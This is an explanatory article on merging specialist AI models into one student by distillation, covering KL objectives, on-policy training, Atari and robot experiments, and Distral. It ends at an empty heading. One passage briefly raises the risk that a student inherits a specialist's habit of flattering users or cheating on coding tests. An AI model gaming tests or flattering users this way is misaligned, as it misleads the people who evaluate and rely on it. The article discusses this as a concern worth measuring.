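# Combining specialist AI models into one by distillation

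## Why specialists are trained apart and then combined

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers first used it to turn a large model, or a group of models, into a smaller one that costs less to run. Many developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now also use it to combine skills. They further train several copies of a model, called specialists, each on a single kind of task, such as mathematics or programming. They then train a single student to do what all the specialists can do. In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Lambert and Timbers (2026) trace the current form of the practice to Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash of January 2026, and count more than ten specialists behind some later models.

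A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, then randomly picks the next token according to those probabilities. This makes it a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an update to the model's parameters makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. One complete attempt is called a rollout. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved during training. Specialists usually start from the same checkpoint as one another, and often the student starts from it too.

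### The case for separate training

Each kind of task needs its own way of grading, as Ma, Wei and colleagues explain in *MOPD* (2026). A program can check a mathematical answer against the known result. Software tasks need a sandbox, a sealed-off computer in which the model's code can run, and creative writing needs a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. A developer can still train one model on a mixture of all these tasks, but then every task changes the same parameters. This can cause a problem usually called negative transfer, in which an improvement on one task lowers performance on another with conflicting needs (Crawshaw, *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks*, 2020).

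Ma and colleagues trained three specialists from Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open language model with 30 billion parameters, one each for mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. For comparison, they trained a single model by reinforcement learning on all three at once. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of real problems from open-source software projects, the specialist solved 51.2% of the tasks and the jointly trained model 48.8%. On IFBench, which tests whether a model follows instructions exactly, the specialist scored 78.4% and the joint model 75.0%. In mathematics, the joint model scored about two points lower than the specialist on one competition test and no lower on another. Training a model on the three kinds of task in turn gave worse results. That model kept nearly all of the gain in instruction following, which came first, but ended with only 57% of the mathematics specialist's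 gain, and its accuracy in mathematics fell while it trained on software. The outcome may also depend on the order of the stages, and *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a small on-device model, gives this risk as one reason for not training in turn.

It is less clear that joint training always reduces performance. In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026), joint reinforcement learning reached 103.5% (give or take about four points) of the specialists' gains on the kinds of task they had trained for, so it lost nothing measurable. Ma and colleagues were comparing joint training with their own method. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes a controlled comparison in which joint training and distillation had similar average scores but differed much more on individual tests. The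 case for specialists therefore rests at least as much on how developers organise their work as on performance.

The argument for training specialists separately is strong. Reinforcement learning runs often fail or need new settings, and each change means starting again. Ma and colleagues point out that restarting a joint run sends every task back to the beginning, whereas with separate specialists only one team loses its progress. Lambert and Timbers also see a large advantage in being able to divide the work within a big organisation. Each team can pick its own method. The specialists in *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) came partly from reinforcement learning and partly from supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on written examples. A team can also test its specialist before it is combined with the rest, an advantage that *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) mentions. Some specialists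 shape how a model behaves as well as what it can do. Beam had one specialist for reasoning and tool use and another for helpfulness, safety and conversation. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists, including one for safety and one for abstaining from an answer.

Users, however, need one model with all of these skills, and *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) starts from that need. Running and maintaining a separate model for every kind of task is expensive, as *Beyond Policy Discrepancy* (2026) notes. The Solar Open 2 team had a related problem during training. Its twelve specialists, with 250 billion parameters each, did not fit on the processors together, so the team loaded them one at a time as needed. A single request may also require several skills, such as writing a program that follows a written specification exactly. A service that sent each request to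 one specialist could not use the skills of the others.

### Soft targets and temperature

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean set out the classic form of distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They worked with classifiers, which sort inputs such as photographs into classes. An ordinary training label marks one class as right and all the others as equally wrong, whereas a trained network gives each class a probability. For a picture of a BMW, it may give "garbage truck" a small probability and "carrot" a far smaller one, and the ratio between the two contains information about which things resemble each other. These probabilities are called soft targets when a student model is trained to match them.

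The informative probabilities can be very small, though. A network may give a certain handwritten 2 a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, and numbers so close to zero hardly affect training. Hinton and colleagues dealt with this by means of a temperature. A network computes a raw score $z_i$ for each class $i$, the logit, and turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

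$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where the temperature $T$ is normally 1. A higher $T$ flattens the probabilities. At $T = 3$ each one shrinks or grows in proportion to its cube root, so that the 3 now has about a hundredth of the probability of the 2, and the 7 about a thousandth, which is enough to learn from. The student trains at the same raised temperature and goes back to 1 for use.

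On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 test errors, and a smaller network trained only on the labels made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large network's soft targets, it made 74. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training data. After they corrected one parameter that had made it too reluctant to answer "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, although it had learned about them only from the small probabilities of "3" in the soft targets for other digits. A teacher's probabilities can evidently pass on more than the training examples show, including unwanted traits.

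Hinton and colleagues also encountered an early version of the problem of combining specialists in their 2015 work. They trained 61 specialists for an image collection with 15,000 labels. Each specialist started from the general model's parameters and was trained on a group of classes that the general model tended to confuse. Used together with the general model, the specialists raised accuracy from 25.0% to 26.1%. Hinton and colleagues wrote that they had not yet shown that they could distil the specialists back into a single network.

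### Forward and reverse KL

Distillation needs a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. For a given text so far, let $p(v)$ be the teacher's probability for the next token $v$, and $q(v)$ the student's. The divergence has two forms:

$$\text{forward KL} = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)} \qquad\qquad \text{reverse KL} = \sum_v q(v)\,\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

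Forward KL averages over the teacher's choices, and reverse KL over the student's. Both are zero if the models agree exactly and positive otherwise. Training on soft targets minimises forward KL, because the loss differs from it only by a term that does not depend on the student.

Suppose the text so far is "We met at the", and the teacher gives "station" a probability of 0.49, "hotel" 0.49 and "of" 0.02. Suppose too that the student cannot reproduce this pattern and can reach only two others. It can spread itself evenly, with one third on each word, or it can put 0.90 on "station" and 0.05 on each of the other two. With natural logarithms the divergences are these:

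| Student | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Even: 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Concentrated: 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.48 |

Forward KL is lower for the even student. The teacher would write "hotel" about half the time, but the concentrated student rarely would, which adds 0.49 × log(0.49/0.05), or about 1.12, to the concentrated student's total. Reverse KL is lower for the concentrated student. The even student would write "of" a third of the time, but the teacher hardly ever would, which adds 0.33 × log(0.33/0.02), or about 0.94, to the even student's total. Reverse KL does not penalize the concentrated student for neglecting "hotel", because that student seldom writes it. A student concentrated on "hotel" would score the same. Forward KL thus spreads the student over all of the teacher's choices, even if the student then writes some nonsense, while reverse KL concentrates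 it on some of them. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026), like much other work, calls these behaviors mode-covering and mode-seeking.

The example depends on the student's limits. A student with enough capacity to match the teacher, trained to the optimum, would end up the same under either measure. But language models rarely meet those conditions, according to *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026). A student of the same design as its specialists could in principle match any one of them, but one set of parameters may not be able to match all of them at once.

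*MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) argues for reverse KL in text generation because a prompt may have many acceptable replies and one correct reply is often enough. Training this way could make the student's writing monotonous, but the paper reports little sign of that. In one test, 99.0% of the four-word sequences in the student's output were distinct, against 99.5% for a model trained only on the written examples. The paper did not measure how many different answers the student would give to the same prompt, where a narrowing would be easiest to see.

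### Whose rollouts the student learns from

KL compares two models at one point in a text, so a developer must also choose which texts to use. In off-policy distillation, the student trains on text the teacher produced, while in on-policy distillation, the student writes its own rollouts and the teacher scores them token by token. Either method can be used with forward or reverse KL, and *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) varied the two choices separately. The recipe Lambert and Timbers describe for 2026 models pairs on-policy training with reverse KL. The two fit together well because reverse KL averages over the student's choices, which the student's own rollouts supply.

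Off-policy training suffers from exposure bias. For example, a student trained only on a teacher's flawless solutions to arithmetic problems might write at the fourth step that 7 × 8 is 54. None of its training examples continues from such a slip, so it has not learned to detect and correct the error, and everything it writes afterwards builds on a wrong number. *Typhoon-S* (2026) gives this as the reason for adding on-policy distillation. Song and Zheng cite an older result on how such errors accumulate in imitation learning. If the student makes errors at a small rate ε in the situations that the expert would reach, the resulting loss in performance over a task of *T* steps can in the worst case grow as ε*T*², so doubling the length of the task can quadruple the loss.

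Gu and colleagues looked for this accumulation in a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 model distilled from a teacher twelve times its size. In students trained on fixed text, the excess error kept growing as the response went on, but in the student trained on its own rollouts it was much lower and stopped growing after about 150 tokens. The result fits the theory, but that student also trained with reverse KL while the others used forward KL, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the rollouts from that of the reverse KL.

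In on-policy training, the teacher has to score text it would never have written, and Song and Zheng warn that even a capable teacher can mislead a student whose text begins with a mistake.

### The recovery rate, and what it leaves open

To judge a combined model, one needs to know how much of the specialists' improvement it has kept. If $s$ is the score of the starting model on some test, $t$ the specialist's score and $c$ the combined model's, then

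$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{c - s}{t - s}$$

On SWE-bench Verified, Ma and colleagues' starting model scored 35.8%, their software specialist 51.2%, and the model they combined by distillation 50.4%. The combined model gained 14.6 points over the starting model, compared with the specialist's 15.4, which is a recovery rate of about 95%. A rate of zero means the combined model is no better than the starting model, and a rate above 100% means it is better than the specialist. The jointly trained model scored 48.8%, a recovery rate of 84%. The gap between the two rates comes from a difference of 1.6 points on a test that Ma and colleagues ran only once per task, so it may be due to chance.

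Developers can produce a single model in several ways. They can distil the specialists into a student, either off-policy, by fine-tuning the student on the specialists' rollouts, or on-policy, which is called multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD). They can merge the specialists by averaging or adding their weights, without further training. Or they can skip the specialists and train one model on all the tasks with reinforcement learning, either jointly or in sequence. *MOPD-Router* (2026) compares these options and lists DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 among the models whose developers chose MOPD. The method in *Beyond Policy Discrepancy* combines two of the options, merging the specialists first and distilling afterwards.

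Combining specialists raises three questions: what the combined model loses, which teacher it follows when two disagree, and which dispositions it picks up along with the skills. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way across tasks, such as flattering users or cheating on tests. The recovery rate helps little with the last question, because a student that has copied a specialist's way of cheating on a coding test may score as well as one that has learned to program.

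## Policy distillation: train the specialists separately, then imitate them

Hinton and colleagues left open whether specialists could be distilled back into a single network. Later in 2015, two groups did this with networks that play video games. Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015) named the method in *Policy Distillation*. They used reinforcement learning to train a separate network on each of several Atari games, then trained one student to imitate them all. The largest student had 6.8 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the model that Ma and colleagues used, and its scores can't be used to predict how distillation affects a language model. But developers still have to choose a loss and decide whose states the student learns from, and these early experiments isolate the effects of those choices well.

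### From game-playing networks to one student

Each teacher was a deep Q-network, or DQN. A DQN takes the last few screen images as input and outputs a number for each joystick action, called its Q-value. The Q-value is an estimate of the total future score if the player takes that action now and plays well afterwards, with later points counting for less. The DQN plays the action with the highest Q-value.

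Rusu and colleagues first trained one DQN teacher per game, each in isolation, and froze it. Distral, a later method, instead ties the specialists to a shared policy while they learn. Each frozen teacher then played its game, choosing 5% of its actions at random for variety, and the team stored the screen images with the Q-values of all the actions. Each game had its own store of ten hours of play. The teachers took turns adding to the stores, and after each new hour of play the student trained for 10,000 steps, each on examples from one randomly chosen game.

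The student shared most of its layers across games but had a separate output layer for each, since the games have different valid actions. In both training and use, a label identified the game and selected the output layer, so the student didn't have to infer which game it was playing. It learned only from the teachers' Q-values, not from game scores. The teachers' play generated all the training states, so this was off-policy distillation.

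### Why a low temperature worked best

Q-values are not probabilities, so it was not obvious what the student should match. Suppose that in some state the teacher's Q-values are 2.03 for "right", 2.00 for "left" and 1.90 for "fire". Rusu and colleagues compared three losses:

- **Squared error.** The student learns to output the same Q-values. But a student that outputs 2.01 for "right" and 2.02 for "left" has a squared error of only 0.0008 and still picks the wrong action. Near-ties like this are common in Atari games, where a single action lasts a fraction of a second and seldom matters much.
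- **Highest-valued action.** The student learns to predict "right" and nothing else, as if "left" were as bad as "fire". If the teacher's ranking of two close actions is just noise, the student learns the noise as a rule.
- **KL.** The softmax formula turns the Q-values into probabilities, and the student minimises forward KL. At a temperature of 1 the probabilities in the example are 0.35, 0.34 and 0.31, which hardly separates good actions from bad. At 0.01 they are 0.95, 0.05 and almost zero.

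Hinton and colleagues had raised the temperature because a classifier's probabilities are too peaked to show much. Q-values have the opposite problem. Rusu and colleagues tried four temperatures from 0.001 to 1 and settled on 0.01. They then trained students on single games, with these results as percentages of the teacher's score:

| Game | Squared error | Highest-valued action | KL, temperature 0.01 |
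|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 33.9 | 77.6 | 94.7 |
| Freeway | 99.4 | 101.4 | 103.5 |
| Pong | 94.4 | 94.9 | 100.9 |
| Q*bert | 122.2 | 147.6 | 155.0 |

KL came first in all four games, though by little in Freeway, where the teacher was already close to perfect.

### One student for three games, and for ten

For the multi-game tests, the team started each game from positions that human experts had reached, because many Atari games are so predictable that a network can memorise a winning sequence. Each percentage is the student's score divided by the teacher's, so it is not a recovery rate.

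On Freeway, Pong and Q\*bert together, a student about the size of one teacher averaged 116.9% of the teachers' scores. A network of the same design, trained on all three games by reinforcement learning, averaged 83.5% and scored below the teachers in every game. Most of the student's lead over its teachers came from Q\*bert, where it scored 150% of the teacher's score. A student distilled on Q\*bert alone had done slightly better than that, so the gain did not come from combining the games. The test does show that distillation combined the three games with almost no loss in performance.

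Rusu and colleagues attribute the poor joint result to interference between the games, differences in the scale of their scores, and the instability of Q-learning, in which a network trains towards targets that depend on its own changing estimates. Distillation removes the last two problems, since probabilities have the same scale in every game and a frozen teacher gives a fixed target. The network also had spare capacity, since single-game students with a fifteenth of a teacher's parameters matched their teachers on average over ten games. The team explains this by arguing that a DQN needs capacity for all the policies it passes through while learning, and that the final policy needs much less.

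The ten-game student was four times the size of a teacher and averaged 89.3% of its teachers' scores, but results varied widely by game. It beat its teachers at Seaquest (155%), Q\*bert (133%) and Enduro (129%), but reached only 71% at Breakout, 55% at Beamrider and 32% at Space Invaders. Limited capacity may be part of the reason for the low scores. When Rusu and colleagues shrank their single-game students, the Space Invaders score fell most, from 79% of the teacher's score with the largest student to 21% with the smallest.

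"Policy Distillation" doesn't compare its ten-game results with a jointly trained network, because in preliminary runs DQN did no better than chance on most of the games. That failure was largely due to the limits of reinforcement learning in 2015. Ma and colleagues' jointly trained language model came much closer to its specialists, so distillation should not be expected to beat joint training today by as wide a margin as it did in the Atari tests.

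### Actor-Mimic: copying features as well as actions

*Actor-Mimic* (Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov, 2015) also converts DQN outputs into probabilities for a single student to match, but uses a temperature of 1 and one output layer for all games. More importantly, the student chooses the actions during training, which worked better in the paper's experiments. The paper also shows that, for a simplified, linear student, the shortfall against the expert grows only in proportion to the number of steps with this approach, whereas it can grow quadratically in off-policy training.

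Parisotto and colleagues trained a student the size of one expert network to play eight games. They describe it as close to expert level on seven of them, but this is generous because its average score was only 59% of the expert's at Crazy Climber and 68% at Space Invaders. It averaged 127% at Breakout and 288% at Atlantis, but these figures fall to 98% and 108% when best scores are compared, so much of the apparent gain came from steadier play.

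The worst game was Seaquest, at 28%. Parisotto and colleagues suggest that a weak expert may be hard to copy. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Rusu and colleagues' ten-game student, which also learned from a DQN, did best on Seaquest.

Actor-Mimic has an optional second loss. The last hidden layer of a network holds its features, the internal values from which it computes its outputs. With $h(s)$ for the student's features in state $s$ and $h_i(s)$ for those of the expert on game $i$, the full loss is

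$$L = L_{\text{policy}} + \beta\,\lVert f_i(h(s)) - h_i(s)\rVert^2$$

Here $f_i$ is a small extra network that learns to predict the expert's features from the student's, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this part. If the prediction were perfect, the student's features would contain all the information in the expert's.

To help a DQN learn new games, Parisotto and colleagues trained a larger student on 13 games, removed its output layer, and used the remaining parameters as the DQN's starting point on each of seven other games. After three million frames of Breakout, the DQN that started from a student trained with the policy loss alone scored 216, against 29 for one that started from random parameters. Breakout resembles Pong, one of the 13 games, in that the player hits a ball with a paddle. Adding the feature loss raised the score at Star Gunner from about 980 to 18,100, but at Video Pinball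 it cut the score after ten million frames from about 123,000 to 26,000. At Robotank, a first-person game unlike the others, both pretrained networks ended at about 23, well below the 34 of the network that started from random parameters. Pretraining on several experts thus helped most where the new game resembled an old one, and the feature loss could greatly raise or lower the score.

### When the student chooses the states

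Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues (2019), in *Distilling Policy Distillation*, compared training students on the states the teacher visited with training them on the states they reached by their own moves. In 1,000 small generated grid worlds with walls and rewards, the students that chose their own moves needed on average a third as many training steps to recover the teacher's full performance. The likely reason is exposure bias, since a teacher that nearly always makes the same move visits few squares. The advantage disappeared as the teacher's moves became more random. On-policy distillation of language models also trains the student on states it reaches itself, where the state is the text so far.

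This choice has a mathematical cost. Let $\ell(\tau)$ be the total mismatch between student and teacher over a rollout $\tau$. The natural objective is its average over the student's rollouts. The student's parameters $\theta$ affect this average in two ways, because they change the student's probabilities in each state and also change which states it reaches. The gradient, which gives the direction of steepest increase, therefore has two terms:

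$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[\ell(\tau)] = \mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\tau)] + \mathbb{E}[\ell(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)]$$

where $\pi_\theta(\tau)$ is the probability that the student produces the rollout. Many methods keep only the first term. One might hope that this is the gradient of some other objective, but Czarnecki and colleagues prove that in general it is not. If a set of updates is a gradient, then the effect of parameter 2 on the update to parameter 1 must equal the effect of parameter 1 on the update to parameter 2. The shortened update fails this test. Without an objective that falls at every small step, nothing guarantees that training will settle.

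Training often converges anyway. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that a student with separate parameters for every state converges to the teacher if it trains on imitation alone. Training may not converge when it also includes rewards. In their counterexample, the student first goes to room A or room B and then turns left or right. One parameter controls the turn in both rooms, so the student must turn left equally often in each. Turning left loses 1 point in A and none in B, while turning right loses 2 points in A and 3 in B. The teacher turns right in B, and the imitation loss applies only there.

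While the student mostly visits room A, the rewards outweigh the imitation loss and it learns to turn left. Room B then has the lower overall loss, so the student starts going there. In B the imitation loss outweighs the rewards, so the student learns to turn right. That gives B the higher overall loss, so the student returns to A and the cycle repeats forever.

To fix this, researchers can restore the missing term by adding a reward at each step equal to minus the imitation loss at the next step. The student then also learns to avoid states in which it would differ from the teacher. Czarnecki and colleagues note that researchers often force training to settle by lowering the learning rate or stopping early, which can hide the problem. Their tests used tables of parameters, and they left deep networks to future work, so the proof suggests that large models might cycle but isn't evidence that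 they do in practice.

### When a student can surpass its teacher

A student that copies its teacher perfectly also copies its mistakes. Czarnecki and colleagues damaged a teacher by switching its preferred action in a quarter of the states it visited. Students that only copied this teacher ended with about 2 to 4 points, and adding the real rewards brought them to about 6.5. Students that imitated the teacher only in states where its expected future reward was higher than their own reached about 7, the teacher's full performance. If the estimates of those rewards are exact, this method provably produces a student at least as good as the teacher.

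Another method, which can take the student further, adds $V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$ to the real reward at every step, where $V(s)$ is the teacher's estimate of the future reward from state $s$. Over a whole rollout these additions cancel except for the value of the first state, which the student cannot change, so the best policy is the same as without a teacher. A bad teacher can slow the student down but does not limit what it can eventually learn. In a test with a teacher that always walked to the wrong end of a corridor, the students that copied its moves failed, but the student trained this way still learned.

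A student therefore needs information beyond the teacher's choice of actions to surpass the teacher reliably. The Atari students sometimes surpassed their teachers without such information, which Rusu and colleagues attribute to regularisation, meaning that distillation tends to smooth out quirks of the teacher's training. This plausibly explains the gain at Q\*bert, but regularisation doesn't guarantee that a student will surpass its teacher.

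### Several experts in one robot controller

Robotics researchers still use policy distillation in much the same form, usually with a method called DAgger. The student controls the robot, and an expert supplies the action it would have taken in each state the student reaches.

In *Parkour in the Wild*, Rudin, He and colleagues (2025) trained nine experts for the four-legged robot ANYmal D, each on one kind of terrain, and distilled them into one policy. The experts had a map of the ground's height, while the student had to rely on depth cameras. In simulation, the average success rate across the nine terrains was 96% for the experts, each on its own terrain, and 86% for the student. The loss was large where precision mattered, as on stepping stones (from 99% to 73%), and where terrains looked alike. For example, a thin wall and a box look the same to the cameras until the robot starts to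 climb. Unlike the Atari student, which was given a label for the game, this student had to infer which expert to imitate.

Rudin and colleagues then trained the student further by reinforcement learning, on the original nine terrains and some new ones. Its average success rate on the original nine rose to 99%, higher than the experts'. They also tested the policies on a course that combined a gap with a climb, which none of them had trained on. Every expert failed, the distilled student succeeded 10% of the time, and the student with further training succeeded 82% of the time. Reinforcement learning from scratch solved only some of the terrains. Distillation had produced a student good enough for reinforcement learning to improve, much as the grid-world results would suggest.

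Letting the student choose the states can also leave gaps. In *APEX*, Wang, Leng and colleagues (2026) distilled six experts for a humanoid robot, which covered walking, crawling, standing up, lying down, and climbing onto and off a platform. A student that always starts on the ground gets no practice at climbing down until it has learned to climb up, so the team started many training runs partway through, each covering one skill or two consecutive ones. The resulting policy completed 95.4% of 1,000 simulated trials on long courses. The experts for the four full-body manoeuvres had succeeded between 98.8% and 100% of the time on their own, but small failure rates add up over a course that combines several manoeuvres. With this policy, the real robot also climbed onto and off a platform 0.8 metres high, which is more than the length of its legs.

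Student capacity is a limit here too. In *From Experts to a Generalist* (2025), a three-layer network proved too small to hold several humanoid experts, so the team replaced it with a Transformer, the design behind most language models. *Distillation for Efficient Multitask Manipulation Policies via Conditional Flow Matching* (2026) reports that students for a simulated robot arm beat the average of their single-task experts, by a margin that grew with the number of tasks until the student ran out of capacity. In *Generalizing Agentic Robotics via Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, Liu, Dao and colleagues (2026) used MOPD, the language-model version of the method, to combine two planners that control robots by calling software tools. The student averaged 58.9% success against the specialists' 56.9% in a single simulated evaluation.

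## Distral: tie the specialists to a shared policy while they learn

In policy distillation, the specialists train separately, so each has to learn from scratch even the behaviour that their tasks have in common, such as walking or getting through a corridor. A specialist whose task rarely gives a reward may never learn that behaviour. *Distral* (Teh, Bapst and colleagues, 2017), short for "distill and transfer learning", passes it between specialists during training. The method trains one policy for each task alongside a shared policy that imitates them all. Each task policy loses some reward when it departs from the shared one.

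Training a single network on all the tasks also shares learning across them, but risks negative transfer. Distral instead ties together the policies' action probabilities, so the networks can behave alike even with quite different parameters.

### Reward, penalty and bonus

Let $\pi_i$ be the policy for task $i$, $R_i$ the reward on that task, and $\pi_0$ the shared policy. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ of task $i$ is worth

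$$G_i(a,s) = R_i(a,s) - c_{\text{KL}}\,K_i(s) + c_{\text{Ent}}\,H_i(s)$$

The second term is the penalty. $K_i(s)$ is the KL divergence of the task policy from the shared policy in state $s$, averaged over the task policy's choices, and $c_{\text{KL}}$ sets its weight. The third term is a bonus for the task policy's entropy $H_i(s)$, which is the average of $-\log \pi_i(a|s)$ over the same choices. Entropy is highest when a policy chooses all actions with equal probability, so the bonus rewards the policy for continuing to try different actions.

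Distral maximises the total over all tasks and steps:

$$J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{\pi_i}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, G_i(a_t,s_t)\Big]$$

where $a_t$ and $s_t$ are the action and state at step $t$, and $\gamma$, a number just below 1, makes later steps count for less. The average runs over each task policy's own rollouts.

Two other constants shorten the formulas. The first, $\alpha = c_{\text{KL}}/(c_{\text{KL}}+c_{\text{Ent}})$, is the KL penalty's share of the sum of the two coefficients. At $\alpha = 0$ nothing ties the tasks together, and at $\alpha = 1$ there is no entropy bonus. The second, $\beta = 1/(c_{\text{KL}}+c_{\text{Ent}})$, is large when both coefficients are small and the task's own reward dominates.

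### The two alternating steps

The simplest way to maximise $J$ is to alternate between improving the task policies with the shared policy fixed and improving the shared policy with the task policies fixed.

**The task step.** With $\pi_0$ fixed, each task is a separate problem. Let $Q_i(a,s)$ be the total that the policy can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, including later penalties and bonuses. The best probabilities in that state maximise

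$$\sum_a \pi_i(a|s)\left[Q_i(a,s) + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}\log \pi_0(a|s) - \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi_i(a|s)\right]$$

The probabilities must add up to 1, so at the maximum it cannot pay to move a little probability from one action to another. This requires the bracket to have the same value for every action. Solving for $\pi_i$ gives

$$\pi_i(a|s) \propto \pi_0(a|s)^{\alpha}\,\exp\big(\beta A_i(a,s)\big)$$

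Here $A_i$ is the advantage, which is $Q_i$ minus the value of the state. Subtracting the same number for every action does not change the ratios between their probabilities. The shared policy supplies the starting probabilities, and the exponential shifts them towards the actions with the highest value on task $i$. A power $\alpha$ below 1 first flattens the shared policy, as a raised temperature flattens soft targets.

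**The shared step.** Only one part of $J$ depends on $\pi_0$:

$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\sum_i \sum_s d_i(s) \sum_a \pi_i(a|s)\,\log \pi_0(a|s)$$

where $d_i(s)$ measures how often task $i$ visits state $s$, with later visits counting for less. This is the log-probability that the shared policy gives to the actions the task policies took. Maximising it is ordinary distillation, off-policy and with forward KL, with the task policies as teachers. In each state the best shared policy is the average of the task policies, weighted by how often each task visits the state. Teh and colleagues call it the centroid. Policy distillation would end here, but Distral uses the result in the next task step.

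### Agreement grows and disagreement cancels

Suppose two tasks share a state with two actions, "left" and "right", and visit it equally often. The shared policy starts with a probability of 0.50 for each action, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$. On each task, the preferred action has an advantage of 1 and the other has 0. The advantages stay fixed in this example, although real ones change as the policies do.

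In the first round the shared policy favours neither action, so each task policy gives its preferred action a probability of $e/(e+1)$, or 0.73. If both tasks prefer "left", the shared policy then also gives "left" a probability of 0.73. The second round uses the square roots of 0.73 and 0.27, which are about 0.86 and 0.52. Multiplying the first by $e$ and rescaling raises the probability of "left" in each task policy to 0.82. If the tasks prefer opposite actions, their policies average to 0.50 for each action in every round.

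| Probability | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared policy, "left", both tasks prefer it | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Shared policy, "left", tasks disagree | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Each task's preferred action, tasks disagree | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Distral therefore reinforces what the tasks agree on, while their disagreements cancel in the shared policy as long as the tasks visit the state equally often. If the task that prefers "left" visited the state three times as often as the other, the shared policy would move to 0.62 for "left" in the first round.

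Tying specialists to a shared policy holds back those that disagree. A specialist trained alone with the same entropy bonus would give its preferred action a probability of 0.88. Tied specialists also reach 0.88 if they agree, but only 0.73 if they disagree.

A preference can also spread to a task where no reward has yet supported it. Suppose the second task's policy has not found any reward, so both advantages for that task are zero. After the first round, the shared policy gives "left" a probability of 0.62, and in the second round the second task's policy gives it 0.56. This helps if "left" also leads to the second task's reward. An unwanted habit could spread in the same way, though Teh and colleagues did not test for that.

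The entropy bonus limits how far this goes. Without it ($\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 1$), the probability in the agreeing tasks would rise from 0.73 to 0.88 to 0.95 and on towards certainty. Teh and colleagues warn that if one task is much easier than the rest, the shared policy and all the task policies could settle on its solution before the policies for the harder tasks had found any reward, and then explore too little to find any.

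### Separate networks or added ones

The task policies and the shared policy can each have their own network. Teh and colleagues also tried a two-column design, in which the logits for task $i$ are a sum:

$$\alpha\,h_0(a|s) + \beta\,f_i(a|s)$$

The shared network produces $h_0$, and a second network, $f_i$, produces a smaller correction specific to the task. Turning their sum into probabilities gives a policy with exactly the form of the task step. Rewards from every task train the shared network directly, and anything it learns changes every task policy at once. With separate networks, a task policy picks up shared behaviour only as the penalty pulls it closer to the shared policy. But the faster transfer may stop a task policy from exploring alternatives of its own.

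Alternating between the two steps can be slow with deep networks, so Teh and colleagues trained all the networks at the same time in their larger experiments. They tested each of the two designs with the penalty alone and with both the penalty and the entropy bonus, making four versions of Distral.

### Grid worlds, mazes and laser tag

The first test was a small grid with two rooms joined by a corridor. Each task had its goal in a different place. The agent lost 0.1 points per step and 0.5 for hitting a wall, and gained 1 for reaching the goal. The version of Distral used here, which had alternating steps and no entropy bonus, learned much faster than policies trained separately for each task.

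In the corridor, the shared policy learned to keep going in the same direction, even though some tasks need the agent to go left and others right. This worked because the state included the agent's previous move, so "in the corridor, moving left" and "in the corridor, moving right" were different states, and in each of them the same move suited most tasks. Whether differences between tasks cancel out in the shared policy therefore depends on what that policy can observe.

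The larger tests used DeepMind Lab, a 3D environment that the agent sees in first person. They covered eight mazes with fixed layouts, four navigation tasks on maps that changed with every attempt, and eight games of laser tag against computer-controlled opponents. Teh and colleagues compared Distral with three baselines, all trained with A3C, a reinforcement learning algorithm in which many workers gather experience in parallel. The first trained a separate network for each task, the second trained a single network on all the tasks, and the third used the two-column design without the KL penalty. The team ran each method 36 times, four times for each of nine settings.

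In the mazes, all four versions of Distral learned faster than the baselines and finished with higher scores. The two-column versions learned fastest. Versions without the entropy bonus improved quickly but finished with lower scores, which Teh and colleagues attribute to too little exploration late in training. The single network and the two-column baseline did well in some runs, but in others they failed to learn or got worse after a good start. Since the two-column baseline differs from Distral mainly in lacking the penalty, the penalty probably explains much of Distral's stability. The navigation tasks gave similar results.

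The results were different for laser tag, where the tasks varied most and some required skills, such as jumping, that others did not. Distral clearly beat the single network but was not significantly better than separate training. The versions with separate networks did better than the two-column ones, especially early on. The curves for all three sets come from each method's best settings, with four runs apiece, so small differences between versions mean little. But the overall pattern, like the two-action example, suggests that sharing helps most when tasks call for the same behaviour.

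Le and Ta (2023) found something similar in their own grid worlds in *Distill Knowledge in Multi-task Reinforcement Learning with Optimal-Transport Regularization*. Distral greatly improved learning where every task led through the same long corridor, but it did about as well as separate training in a maze where the tasks led to different areas.

### The shared policy is a default

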